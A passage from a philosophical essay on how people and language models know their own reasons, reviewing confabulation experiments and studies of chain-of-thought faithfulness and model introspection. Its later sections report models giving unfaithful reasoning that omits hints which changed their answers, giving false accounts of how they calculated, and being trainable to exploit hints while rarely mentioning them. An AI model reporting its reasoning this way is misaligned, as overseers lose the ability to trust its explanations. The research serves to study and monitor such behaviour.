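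Eslami proposes identifying a person's reasons partly by how well they fit her character. He applies this to Arto Laitinen's example of Ollie, who flees a burning building and leaves his family inside, although he thinks the danger to them outweighs the danger to himself. If Ollie has often put himself first, Eslami says, he doesn't really give his family the priority he claims. If Ollie has always cared for them, perhaps he was in shock and didn't flee intentionally. But neither explanation fits a devoted father who, just this once, deliberately saves himself. Nor could we tell from Jeanne's character whether she relies on the poll or on Paris.

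Eslami remarks in passing, more usefully, that a person can sometimes correct herself by imagining relevantly different situations and asking whether she would still act the same way. The donor can ask whether she would have given the money anonymously. Jeanne can imagine that there had been no poll. But if she then asks herself whether the Socialists will win, she will answer that they will, because she thinks the Paris result is enough. To learn that her belief rests on the poll, she has to predict how she would react to losing it, and that prediction is about herself, not the election.

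### Four conditions for a true answer

Someone who states her reason by judging what good reason there is will be right if the following conditions hold:

1. Her judgement expresses a belief that she really holds. Pierre's judgement about his wife's word does not.
2. That belief disposes her to infer or act accordingly. The donor believes that the hospital's need is a good reason to give, but this doesn't dispose her to give.
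3. That disposition produced, or now sustains, the particular attitude or action in question. The woman leaving the room is disposed to obey the order, but on this occasion only the train gets her to leave.
4. The question is about her present grounds. If Jeanne's friend wants to know how she first came to expect a Socialist president, the right answer may be that her father predicted it at dinner.

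Jeanne can make sure she meets the fourth condition by asking her friend what the question means. The third is the hardest for her to check. Even if she holds the belief, is disposed to reason from it and understands the question, she won't find out whether her prediction rests on the reason she gave by thinking harder about the election.

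## What do experiments show about the reasons people give?

Jeanne's mistake about the poll is an invented example. To show that real people make such mistakes, a psychologist has to know something about the causes of a person's choice that the person doesn't know. Some experimenters vary one feature of a situation, measure its effect, and compare this with what people say influenced them. Researchers have since used this method on language models. Other experimenters mislead people about what they chose and then ask them why they chose it.

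### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study presented as a consumer survey in a store. An interviewer showed 52 people four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked to explain their choice, nobody mentioned the stockings' position. When asked whether position might have affected them, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried glance suggesting that they found the question strange.

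An experiment with words gave a similar result. The psychologists had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things such as a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled how often students gave the answers the pairs were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

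People also named influences that seem to have had no effect. Another 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Of those who read the passage, 86 per cent said it had increased the scene's emotional impact, but leaving it out made almost no difference to the average rating of that impact.

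Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices, and that people asked what influenced them work out a plausible cause, as an onlooker might. Their main evidence for this is a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, in which women read a file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. In some versions of the file, the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. Some of the women also expected to meet her. They rated the applicant and said how much each of these five factors had affected their ratings. Other women, the "observers", never saw the file and only said how such factors would affect them.

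In the table, 1 means two sets of answers matched perfectly, 0 means they were unrelated, and a negative number means they tended in opposite directions.

| What the women rated | Their reports compared with the actual effects | Their reports compared with the observers' |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

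The women described very accurately what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but their explanations of the other ratings were no more accurate than guesses. The observers gave much the same answers throughout. Nisbett and Wilson argue that if the women had known their own minds in some special way, they should have done better than the observers.

Each of these figures compares only five pairs of averages, one for each factor, so we can learn little from it about whether any particular woman knew what had influenced her. Critics who reanalysed the data reported clear evidence that the women did have access to their own mental processes. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, also object to treating the similarity between participants and observers as evidence. They add that the other results don't hold up once we allow for demand characteristics, the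 cues that reveal to participants what an experimenter expects.

Other psychologists repeated and defended some of the studies in the 1980s, but the debate then stalled. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, quote Peter White's 1987 verdict that the original proposal was "at present untestable", because nobody could establish how much introspection contributes to what people say. They also find the stocking task strange and contrived, and think the experimenters should have offered products that differed in quality.

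### What did the shoppers get wrong?

Suppose a shopper says that she chose the right-hand pair of stockings because it was sheerer. The pair was not sheerer, but she may still be right about why she chose it. Perhaps it looked sheerer to her because she examined it last. Its position would then be an earlier cause of her choice, and its apparent sheerness would be her reason. Or perhaps she thought it looked sheerer and was also inclined to take the last pair she saw. She would be wrong about her reason only if sheerness played no part in her choice and first occurred to her when the interviewer asked.

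We can't tell from the study which of these happened. It shows that position was a cause, but it doesn't rule out sheerness as another. Some philosophers suspect that sceptics ignore this because they assume that every choice has just one true motive. Nisbett and Wilson concede that participants may often have been right to say that something else mattered more than the factor under study, and that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

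If Keeling is right that people must be prepared to treat their motivating reasons as good ones, the position of the stockings also couldn't have been the shopper's motivating reason, because nobody thinks that being on the right makes stockings better. A shopper who doesn't mention position has therefore left out a merely explanatory reason, like Gael's fear of heights. If she denies that position affected her, she may be wrong about the causes of her choice without being wrong about her reason.

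We also can't tell which shoppers were wrong. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people choose the right-hand pair, when about 25 would have chosen it if position made no difference. Then position changed the choice of roughly 15 of those 40, but we can't tell which 15 from what they say. Similarly, about half the students who gave the answers the experimenters were aiming for would probably have given them without learning the word pairs. For one of these students, "my mother uses Tide" may be a good explanation.

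The study of *Rabbit, Run* comes closer to showing that something people named as a cause was not one, since removing the passage they named changed almost nothing. But the average could have stayed the same if the passage moved some readers and put others off. The experimenters had also pointed to the passage and asked about its effect, which may have encouraged people to say it had one. And the students were saying what had moved them emotionally, which is different from giving reasons for a belief or a choice.

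*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection against the usual sceptical reading of the stocking study. According to the article, sceptics confuse the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and mistake reasoning or remembering for introspection. A shopper might be aware of comparing the stockings and settling on a pair without knowing what led her to choose it. This seems right, but it helps the shopper only if she just describes how she decided. If she says that she chose the pair *because* it was sheerer, she is making a claim about a cause.

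### Explaining a choice one didn't make

An experiment using a card trick avoids some of these difficulties. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a second card hidden behind each photograph to give participants the face they had rejected. They picked it up, and the experimenter asked them why they had chosen it.

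Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps as they happened, and no more than 26 per cent even counting those they identified in interviews afterwards. They did no better when the two faces were less alike. When the experimenters described such a trick to the people who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted it. Johansson and colleagues call the effect "choice blindness".

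Raters who didn't know which choices were real found that people explained choices they hadn't made with as much detail, feeling and confidence as real ones. Some explanations could only have come from the photograph the person hadn't chosen. Someone who had chosen a dark-haired woman might say, while holding a picture of a blonde, that she loved blondes. Other explanations reflected the real choice. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said she had chosen the woman for her smile.

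In the 2006 study, Johansson and colleagues collected more reports from 80 new participants and looked for differences that the raters might have missed. They compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of choices that people hadn't made, using more than thirty measures, such as hesitation, sentence complexity and words associated with lying. In the longer reports, people used slightly more nouns and positive adjectives when explaining real choices. But neither difference appeared in the earlier study's reports, and neither was large enough to rule out chance, given how many comparisons they made. By contrast, they found more than twenty differences between the reports of men and women.

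Moore and Haggard, in a commentary published with that study, take the similarity to imply that people may explain their real choices by the same process that produces the false explanations. This goes further than the evidence allows. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. More importantly, similar words can have very different sources. Liars and honest witnesses produce their statements in different ways, yet Johansson and colleagues point out that untrained people can hardly do better than chance at telling lies from truths by the words alone, and that specialised software gets only about 60 to 65 per cent right.

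Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. The group had already found the effect with pictures on a computer screen, which also counts against this explanation. Other laboratories have since repeated the finding, and the original researchers have found the same effect with the taste of jam and the smell of tea. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports an opposite effect, in which people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted because they had reached it by the wrong action. People seem to identify what they chose partly by what they did, which may help explain why a participant who has just pointed at a photograph accepts the one that slides towards her.

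The card trick provides better evidence of false reasons than the stocking study. If a participant says she chose a woman for her blonde hair, but the woman she actually chose had dark hair, then blonde hair was not her reason. This inference doesn't depend on averages or on what else influenced her choice, but it works only when she names something the chosen face lacked. If she says "nice eyes", she may be right, since the woman she actually chose may have had nice eyes too. Johansson and colleagues couldn't link many of the reports to either face.

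### Why looking for good reasons produces these errors

The reasons transparency method predicts mistakes like this. When the experimenter asks the participant why she chose the blonde woman, she can use the method as follows:

1. She considers what good reasons there are for preferring this face.
2. She looks at the photograph and judges that the blonde hair is one.
3. She says, "I chose her because she's blonde."

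She never has to remember making the choice, so nothing in the procedure alerts her to the swap. She might even have started to like this face more while looking at it, so "I like her because she's blonde" could be true even though "I chose her because she's blonde" is false. The method was supposed to reveal present reasons, so this case fails one of the four conditions for a true answer.

The shoppers' answers are just as easy to predict. Someone who considers what makes one pair of stockings better than another will think of the knit, the weave or how sheer they are. She won't think of their position, however long she considers, because it isn't a good reason to prefer a pair. The method also explains why the observers gave the same answers as the women who read the file. Both groups could consider whether an academic record is a good reason to think somebody intelligent, and reach the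 same conclusion.

Nisbett and Wilson would instead explain all this by saying that people name plausible causes. The two explanations usually predict the same answers because a good reason for choosing something is normally a plausible cause of choosing it. Their predictions differ when a plausible cause isn't a good reason. In another of the 1977 studies, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise didn't lower their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of them said it had. A noisy saw is no reason to think a film poor, so they can't have reached this answer by considering good reasons.

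However, the experimenter had apologised for the noise and asked the students directly whether it had influenced them. Answering that question means judging whether one thing caused another, whereas someone asked an open "why?" may look for a justification. The result shows that people sometimes report influences on themselves without using the reasons transparency method, but it leaves open whether they use it when simply asked why.

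### Do people learn their reasons by interpreting themselves?

Peter Carruthers and Quassim Cassam think that people learn their reasons by interpretation. On Carruthers's account, a person understands herself with the same mental faculty that she uses to understand others, though she can also draw on her inner speech and mental images. Cassam thinks that people infer what they think, and why, from evidence about themselves, which can include their thoughts and feelings as well as their behaviour. Experiments like these seem to support such accounts. The argument runs roughly as follows:

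1. When people confabulate, they can't be reporting a reason they have detected directly, because they had no such reason.
2. So they must have worked out what would make sense of their choice.
3. They can't tell these cases from ordinary ones, and they answer just as readily in both.
4. It is simpler to suppose that they use one method throughout than to suppose that they use two.
5. So people ordinarily learn their reasons by working out what would make sense of what they think or do.

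This is a strong argument against anyone who thinks that people detect their reasons directly in ordinary cases and make them up in the laboratory, since they have to explain why people switch methods without noticing. But it doesn't rule out the reasons transparency method, which is also a single method that can produce both the true and the false answers. The participant with the wrong photograph may be considering what is attractive about a face rather than what would explain the behaviour of someone like her.

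Keeling replies that the interpretive account doesn't explain what she calls the confabulation asymmetry. People readily give false reasons for their own attitudes and choices, but they are less inclined to do this for other people's. If the interviewer had asked a shopper why a stranger had picked the right-hand stockings, the shopper might well have said that she had no idea. If people learned their own reasons in the same way as they learn other people's, we would expect them to confabulate about both equally readily. Keeling connects the difference with a rational obligation to be able to explain one's own attitudes. A person who can't say why she believes something fails to meet this obligation, which doesn't extend to explaining her neighbour's beliefs.

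The job-applicant study doesn't test the asymmetry, because the observers were predicting their own reactions rather than explaining someone else's judgement. The experimenters asked them how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much *they* liked her, and gave them a scale that invited an answer. So although the observers were just as ready as the participants to give wrong answers, their answers aren't a counterexample.

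Carruthers could accept the asymmetry but suggest that people interpret themselves and others in the same way and only feel more pressure to answer about themselves. Saying "I don't know" makes a shopper look foolish when the choice was her own but sensible when it was a stranger's. This pressure could come from the obligation that Keeling describes. The asymmetry would then be evidence about when people are willing to answer, but not about how they arrive at their answers.

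In her other reply, Keeling accepts part of Carruthers's account. She distinguishes what a person does from the brain processing that makes it possible, which philosophers call the personal and subpersonal levels. At the subpersonal level, she thinks, learning one's own reasons does resemble learning someone else's, so the brain may well be interpreting. At the personal level, a person who is asked why she expects rain simply considers what justifies expecting it. Keeling compares this to seeing that an ornament is fragile. In both cases, the brain may do a lot of processing although the person infers nothing.

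This account explains how someone can give her reason immediately, without seeming to interpret anything, and still make the mistakes we would expect from interpretation. It could also help explain why Jeanne thinks of the poll first, since subpersonal processing might draw on what she has been reading and worrying about. Keeling needs something like this if the considerations that move people are to be the ones they think of.

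But the same account also relies heavily on subpersonal processes. If interpretation in the brain selects which good reason comes to mind, then whether Jeanne gets the right answer depends mainly on how well her brain interprets her. Her own contribution is to judge that the poll is a good reason, and she could judge the same about Paris just as well. Carruthers might say that accepting this concedes what matters. Keeling can fairly answer that Carruthers still hasn't described what Jeanne herself is doing when she answers her friend. Experiments that record only people's answers are unlikely to settle this dispute, because both accounts allow for the same mistakes.

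### From the laboratory to the supermarket

If the method often gives false answers, it may be too unreliable to provide knowledge even when the answer is true. The error rates in these experiments can't settle how reliable the method is in general. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. Although they add that they were no better at predicting the real influences than the participants were at reporting them, a study designed to produce errors is still a poor guide to how common errors are.

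The card trick is even further from everyday life, where hardly anyone secretly swaps what we chose for what we rejected. But even without a trick, someone may explain a past choice by what seems good about it now. The woman who caught the 18.00 train might do this when a colleague asks her about last Tuesday. Nisbett and Wilson also expect people's explanations to become less accurate with time.

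Most of the experiments concern likings and quick choices, and people may know more about their reasons for beliefs they have tested against evidence. The job-applicant study partly supports this. The women reported accurately what had affected their ratings of intelligence, and Nisbett and Wilson suggest that this is because people broadly agree on what counts as a sign of intelligence. When people are moved by what they regard as good evidence, they can learn what moved them by considering that evidence. Expecting rain because of dark clouds is an example, as is Keeling's expectation in the supermarket that it would be sunny.

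But the women also formed beliefs about how flexible and sympathetic the applicant was, and their reports of why they held these beliefs were almost worthless. Earlier research had found that people tend to rate someone more favourably if they expect to meet her. A manager who is about to work with an applicant may therefore think her more flexible than he otherwise would, and sincerely cite her references as his reason. He would be wise not to rely on his own explanation, and could ask someone who won't be working with her to read the same file.

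None of these experiments quite tests Jeanne's mistake. She had two good reasons and named the wrong one. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of the stockings, and the people with the wrong photographs were mistaken about what they had chosen. To test a mistake like hers, an experimenter would have to give people several pieces of good evidence, ask for their reason, and then withdraw one piece at a time to see which withdrawal changed their minds.

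## Can the reasons an artificial agent gives be trusted?

If a researcher withdrew Jeanne's evidence one piece at a time, she would remember her earlier answers and might try to be consistent with them. A language model is easier to test. The researcher can ask it a question with a piece of evidence, then ask the same question in a new conversation without that evidence, and see whether the answer changes. The researcher can then compare any evidence that changed the answer with the reasons the model gave.

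A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026) describes how developers make one. They first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code. The resulting "base model" continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of example conversations in which an assistant answers well, and often adjust it further towards answers that human raters prefer. In this second phase, nobody checks what the model writes about itself against what is happening inside it.

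Many recent models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. This text often reads like someone thinking aloud, and researchers have hoped to learn from it why a model answers as it does. A chain of thought, or an explanation the model gives afterwards, is faithful if the reasons in it match what produced the answer.

Suppose someone asks a model whether it believes that Oscar Wilde died in Paris. It can reply suitably by answering where Wilde died and putting "I believe that" in front. If asked why, it can state what would be a good reason, such as the site of Wilde's grave. Because it was trained on a great many written justifications, it can usually produce a sensible one, whether or not that reason played any part in its answer.

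A person who states her reason in this way will be right if four conditions hold: her judgement expresses a belief she really holds, that belief disposes her to reason or act accordingly, this disposition produced or sustains the attitude she is explaining, and she is being asked about her present grounds. A model's fluent answers don't show that it meets any of these conditions. But we can test for something like each of them without deciding whether models have beliefs, a question the experiments below don't settle. In place of a belief, we can look for a stable tendency to answer and act as if something were so.

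### Does the answer stay the same?

Pierre said he took his wife's word, but rang the restaurant to check on her. A model's statements can be just as inconsistent. Šekrst studied two families of small models whose developers have published versions from different stages of training. When she asked one of the models to write its diary, it described an ordinary human day. When she asked it to write as a fictional AI, 12 of its 25 entries read like an AI's.

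How the models described themselves also depended heavily on formatting. Developers mark the turns of a conversation with symbols that users don't see. When Šekrst left these out, most of what the models had learned to say about themselves disappeared. This had a larger effect than any rewording of the question she tried.

Šekrst argues that a model's statement about itself is evidence for its truth only if the statement is about that particular model and depends on the state it reports. Someone who says that it is raining gives us evidence about the weather because the rain is part of why she says it. Developers first trained the models she studied on text that contained almost no denials of consciousness, and later on example conversations in which such denials were common. A model that has learned a denial from examples may well produce it whatever is going on inside the model. Šekrst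 points out that the same is true of a model trained to say that it is conscious. Her models were tiny by current standards, so larger ones may be more consistent.

Models can be inconsistent about ordinary facts too. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models give up a correct exam answer when the user objects, and asked the models to predict how often they would do so. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0 per cent for every academic subject, though the actual rate varied by subject. A person may reasonably reconsider when someone disagrees with her, but if a model drops a correct answer because of a bare objection, the answer did not depend much on whatever reason the model gave for it.

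### Do the stated priorities guide the choices?

The hospital donor believed that a new scanner was a good reason to give, but this didn't move her. To find out whether a model has the same problem, researchers need to know what actually guides its choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this by putting the priorities there themselves:

1. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom had one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat. The options always differed in five respects, such as ceiling height and floor area, and the researchers drew a random number between −100 and 100 for how much the character cared about each.
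2. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each character. The models saw the choices but never the numbers.
3. They had the models make new choices on the characters' behalf, and calculated from these how much weight each feature really carried.
4. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature.

For example, suppose Macbeth cares only about ceiling height, with a weight of 80, and floor area, with a weight of −40. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first flat scores 0.9 for height and 0.2 for area, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.9. The first flat gets 80 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.2 = 64 points and the second gets 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.9 = 4, so Macbeth takes the first.

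In the table, 1 means that two sets of numbers rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means that they were unrelated.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the model's choices and the weights the researchers set | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model reported and the weights behind its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, but with reports from a model without this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
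| Weights the model reported after practice in reporting, and the weights behind its choices | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row shows that common sense was little help. Most people like high ceilings, but Macbeth was as likely to hate them as to like them. The models couldn't have worked out their priorities by looking back at their choices either, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation.

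Still, a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for less than a third of the variation in the weights. Practice raised this to a little over half. It also made the models better at reporting the weights they used for 100 new characters, whose preferences nobody had trained into the models. Plunkett and colleagues mention that the best result they know of for people is a correlation of about 0.80.

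The trained models may have been doing something much like what Child describes. Training a model to choose flats with low ceilings may also change its answer when someone asks what makes a flat good for Macbeth. Its report would then be correct without any introspection. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect, and suggest that the training may, as a side effect, have given them a disposition to report the weights.

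That side effect doesn't always occur. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with the Qwen3 family of models and tested them at intervals during training. Early in training, the largest model already chose well. The weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the ones the researchers had set, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Two of the smaller models learned to choose well but tended to report the opposite of their real priorities, and the researchers don't know why.

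Atkinson and colleagues call a report *grounded* if it arises from the process it describes. An accurate report needn't be grounded, since it could be right by luck. To look for grounding, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made good choices for the same character, but only one reported its priorities accurately.

They then estimated how much each component they had added to a model contributed to its choices and to its reports. The two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. They also kept only the components that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the model on the other task. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many components as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the training's effect.

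This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the link that Child's account needs, in which a person's judgment about what is a good reason has the same source as her later action. But the two groups overlapped, so the test can't show whether a particular model should be trusted. An accurate model with a low similarity score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator". The researchers had also chosen simple priorities, which belonged to characters the models were imitating.

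Blandfort and Pawar tested more worrying behaviour, such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and treating people differently according to their background. They compared how often 12 models did these things in different situations with how often the models predicted they would. When the models saw only a description of each situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to how their behaviour varied, with a correlation of 0.04. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar used the same questions to ask about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's behaviour about equally well, with a correlation of 0.28.

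Like the women in the job-applicant study, the models described themselves about as well as an outsider could have from general knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, not knowledge of themselves in particular. The newest models in their study were no better than the smaller ones at identifying what was distinctive about their own behaviour.

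In some tests, there was little to know about a model that wasn't also true of models in general. Models mostly find the same exam subjects hard, for example, so a prediction about models in general is nearly as accurate as one about a particular model. Models differed much more in how they followed rules while carrying out tasks, but in those tests they had to predict a long interaction from its opening situation alone.

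The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The transparency method suggests a speculative explanation. A model that answers "Would you misuse this tool?" by answering "Is it right to misuse this tool?" will say no, much as a man will get the wrong answer if he works out whether he intends to have another drink by asking whether he should. The question about AI agents in general doesn't prompt this substitution. If this explanation is right, asking a model to think harder about what it ought to do won't improve its predictions.

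### Did the stated reason produce this answer?

Even a model whose priorities usually guide its choices may give the wrong reason for a particular answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question. Suppose a model answers B to a physics question, but answers C when the researcher adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the hint caused the change but the chain of thought contains only physics, researchers usually count the chain of thought as unfaithful.

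In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this method to 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found that models often followed an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or a pattern in how earlier answers were arranged, without mentioning either. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models that write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer, on average, than those that mentioned it, so detail was not a sign of faithfulness.

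Young used the same kinds of hint with 12 models, including DeepSeek-R1, from nine developers. All are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and run them. He put 498 multiple-choice questions to them and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The share of these cases in which the model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. A model's training method and family affected this share more than its size did.

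These percentages also depend on how researchers decide what counts as mentioning a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in which the user suggested an answer, two of the methods agreed barely more often than by chance.

Which text we read also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) distinguishes the reasoning that models write first from the answer they then give the user. A keyword search found signs of the hint in 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Such a search can mislead, since a model might mention the professor while checking its answer without having relied on him. But a gap this large suggests that someone who reads only the final answer will miss a good deal.

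Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every unmentioned hint as a sign of unfaithfulness. Any explanation in words leaves out most of what happens inside a model, so it may be incomplete without being false. After confirming the usual result with three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of cases, they examined those cases more closely.

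In one test, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed more than 20 per cent of the time in many settings, and 60 per cent of the time in one. In these cases the chain of thought had contributed to the answer, although it didn't mention the hint. In another test, they had the models answer each question many times. With 16 attempts, one model mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90 per cent of cases. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was a label hidden in the formatting or a row of black squares marking the answers.

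Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it. The professor's opinion leads the model to write a physics argument for C, and the argument leads it to answer C. The position of the stockings may have influenced the shopper in the same way, by making one pair look sheerer.

This is a good objection to the claim that models that don't mention a hint must have made up their reasons. But someone deciding whether to trust the physics argument would still want to know that the model would have argued for B instead of C without the professor's hint. The professor's opinion, unlike the position of the stockings, is also a good reason to answer C, so someone listing every good reason would have included it.

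A hint might influence a model's reasoning in several ways that are hard to see in the text. *Thought Branches* (2025) contrasts a hint that leads a model into an obviously bad argument with one that slightly biases many steps. To tell these apart, the paper restarts the reasoning from different sentences and examines how the final answers change. If the bias builds up gradually, a reader could check every step without finding one clearly due to the hint.

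Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that, on ordinary questions, some models justified their answers without mentioning the consistent bias that produced them. Others used clearly illogical shortcuts to solve problems without saying so. Models that write long chains of thought were generally more faithful, but they did both too.

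A chain of thought that leaves out some causes can still help people notice dangerous behaviour, but this depends on what models continue to write. Young reports Chen and colleagues' finding that training can teach models to exploit hints more often while mentioning this less than 2 per cent of the time.

### How the answer came about

When a colleague asked the woman why she had caught the 18.00 train last Tuesday, she could answer wrongly by considering what was good about catching it. People often ask a model the same kind of question about something it has already done. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined how one of its models added 36 and 59. Inside the model, one process estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method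 children learn at school of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

The model's explanation is an excellent justification, since it shows that the answer is 95. The reasons transparency method would also produce it, because anyone who considers why 36 and 59 make 95 will think of carrying the one. But it is a false account of how the model reached its answer. A user can therefore rely on the explanation to check the sum, but not to learn how the model calculates.

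In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini, a Google model, to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini wrote that it had noted down ideas, pictured elephants on the savanna and "read the poem aloud several times". It couldn't have read anything aloud. Comșa and Shanahan think it was imitating how human writers talk about their work.

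They add that some of its claims could be true of a different model. A model that drafts and revises in its chain of thought before answering might correctly say that it had adjusted the wording, and anyone could read the draft. A record made while a model works is therefore better evidence of how it reached an answer than an explanation it gives afterwards, although the record may be unfaithful too.

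### Does a model need access that outsiders lack?

Much of the research on whether models know themselves asks whether they can introspect. Comșa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They apply this to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. A model can write a sentence, notice that it is wild, and conclude that its temperature is high.

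In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this definition is too generous. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his report is accurate and his fever helped cause it, but he hasn't introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer.

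Song and colleagues therefore require that a model learn about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same or less computation. They tested this by asking four models to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at different temperatures. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same prompt and sentence.

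An earlier experiment found something that looked more like privileged access. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" to a prompt. If a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". They trained Llama 70B on facts about its own responses, and the generally stronger GPT-4o on facts about Llama's responses. On new questions, Llama predicted its own responses correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted them correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. When they reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own responses better than Llama predicted them.

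Binder and colleagues suggest that the models do this by self-simulation. To predict the second letter of its answer, a model would first work out internally what it would say and then pick out the letter. This is close to the transparency method. If the pupil were asked what he would tell a teacher who wanted to know the capital of Peru, he could think about Peru, arrive at "Lima" and report that. He would know what he was going to say better than his classmates did, without having to inspect his own mind.

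Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict features of long responses, such as the name of a story's main character, since they couldn't work out a whole story before answering. A model can find out what it would answer by working out the answer, but this doesn't tell it what influenced that answer, which it would need to know to give its reasons. When Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would change an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time.

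Other researchers have looked for something more like Armstrong's inner scanner. In 2025 Jack Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to the internal activity of Claude models and asked them whether they noticed anything. The models sometimes detected the change. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that his experiment included only altered and normal trials, so a model that could tell only that something was unusual would have done as well as one that could tell that someone had altered its internal activity.

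To separate these possibilities, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added trials in which they used words in the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without directly altering its internal activity. Four open-weight models often reported these trials as alterations too, even when the researchers told them to distinguish the two. This suggests that the models were detecting something unusual, not specifically an alteration. The researchers could not repeat the test on Lindsey's model because it isn't available outside Anthropic.

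Two other studies from 2026 have given mixed results:

- Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, told models to repeat one fixed sentence and try to raise a score, without telling them that the score depended on their internal activity. In 50 attempts the models showed no reliable control over it. In one set of tests, the measured activity drifted in the same direction even when the scores were random.
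- Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained simple programs to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a question correctly. On factual questions where two models differed in whether they got the answer right, a model's own activity was a slightly better guide than the other model's. In mathematics it had no advantage.

The second result shows that a model's internal activity contains information that outsiders lack, but not that the model can use this information when it describes itself.

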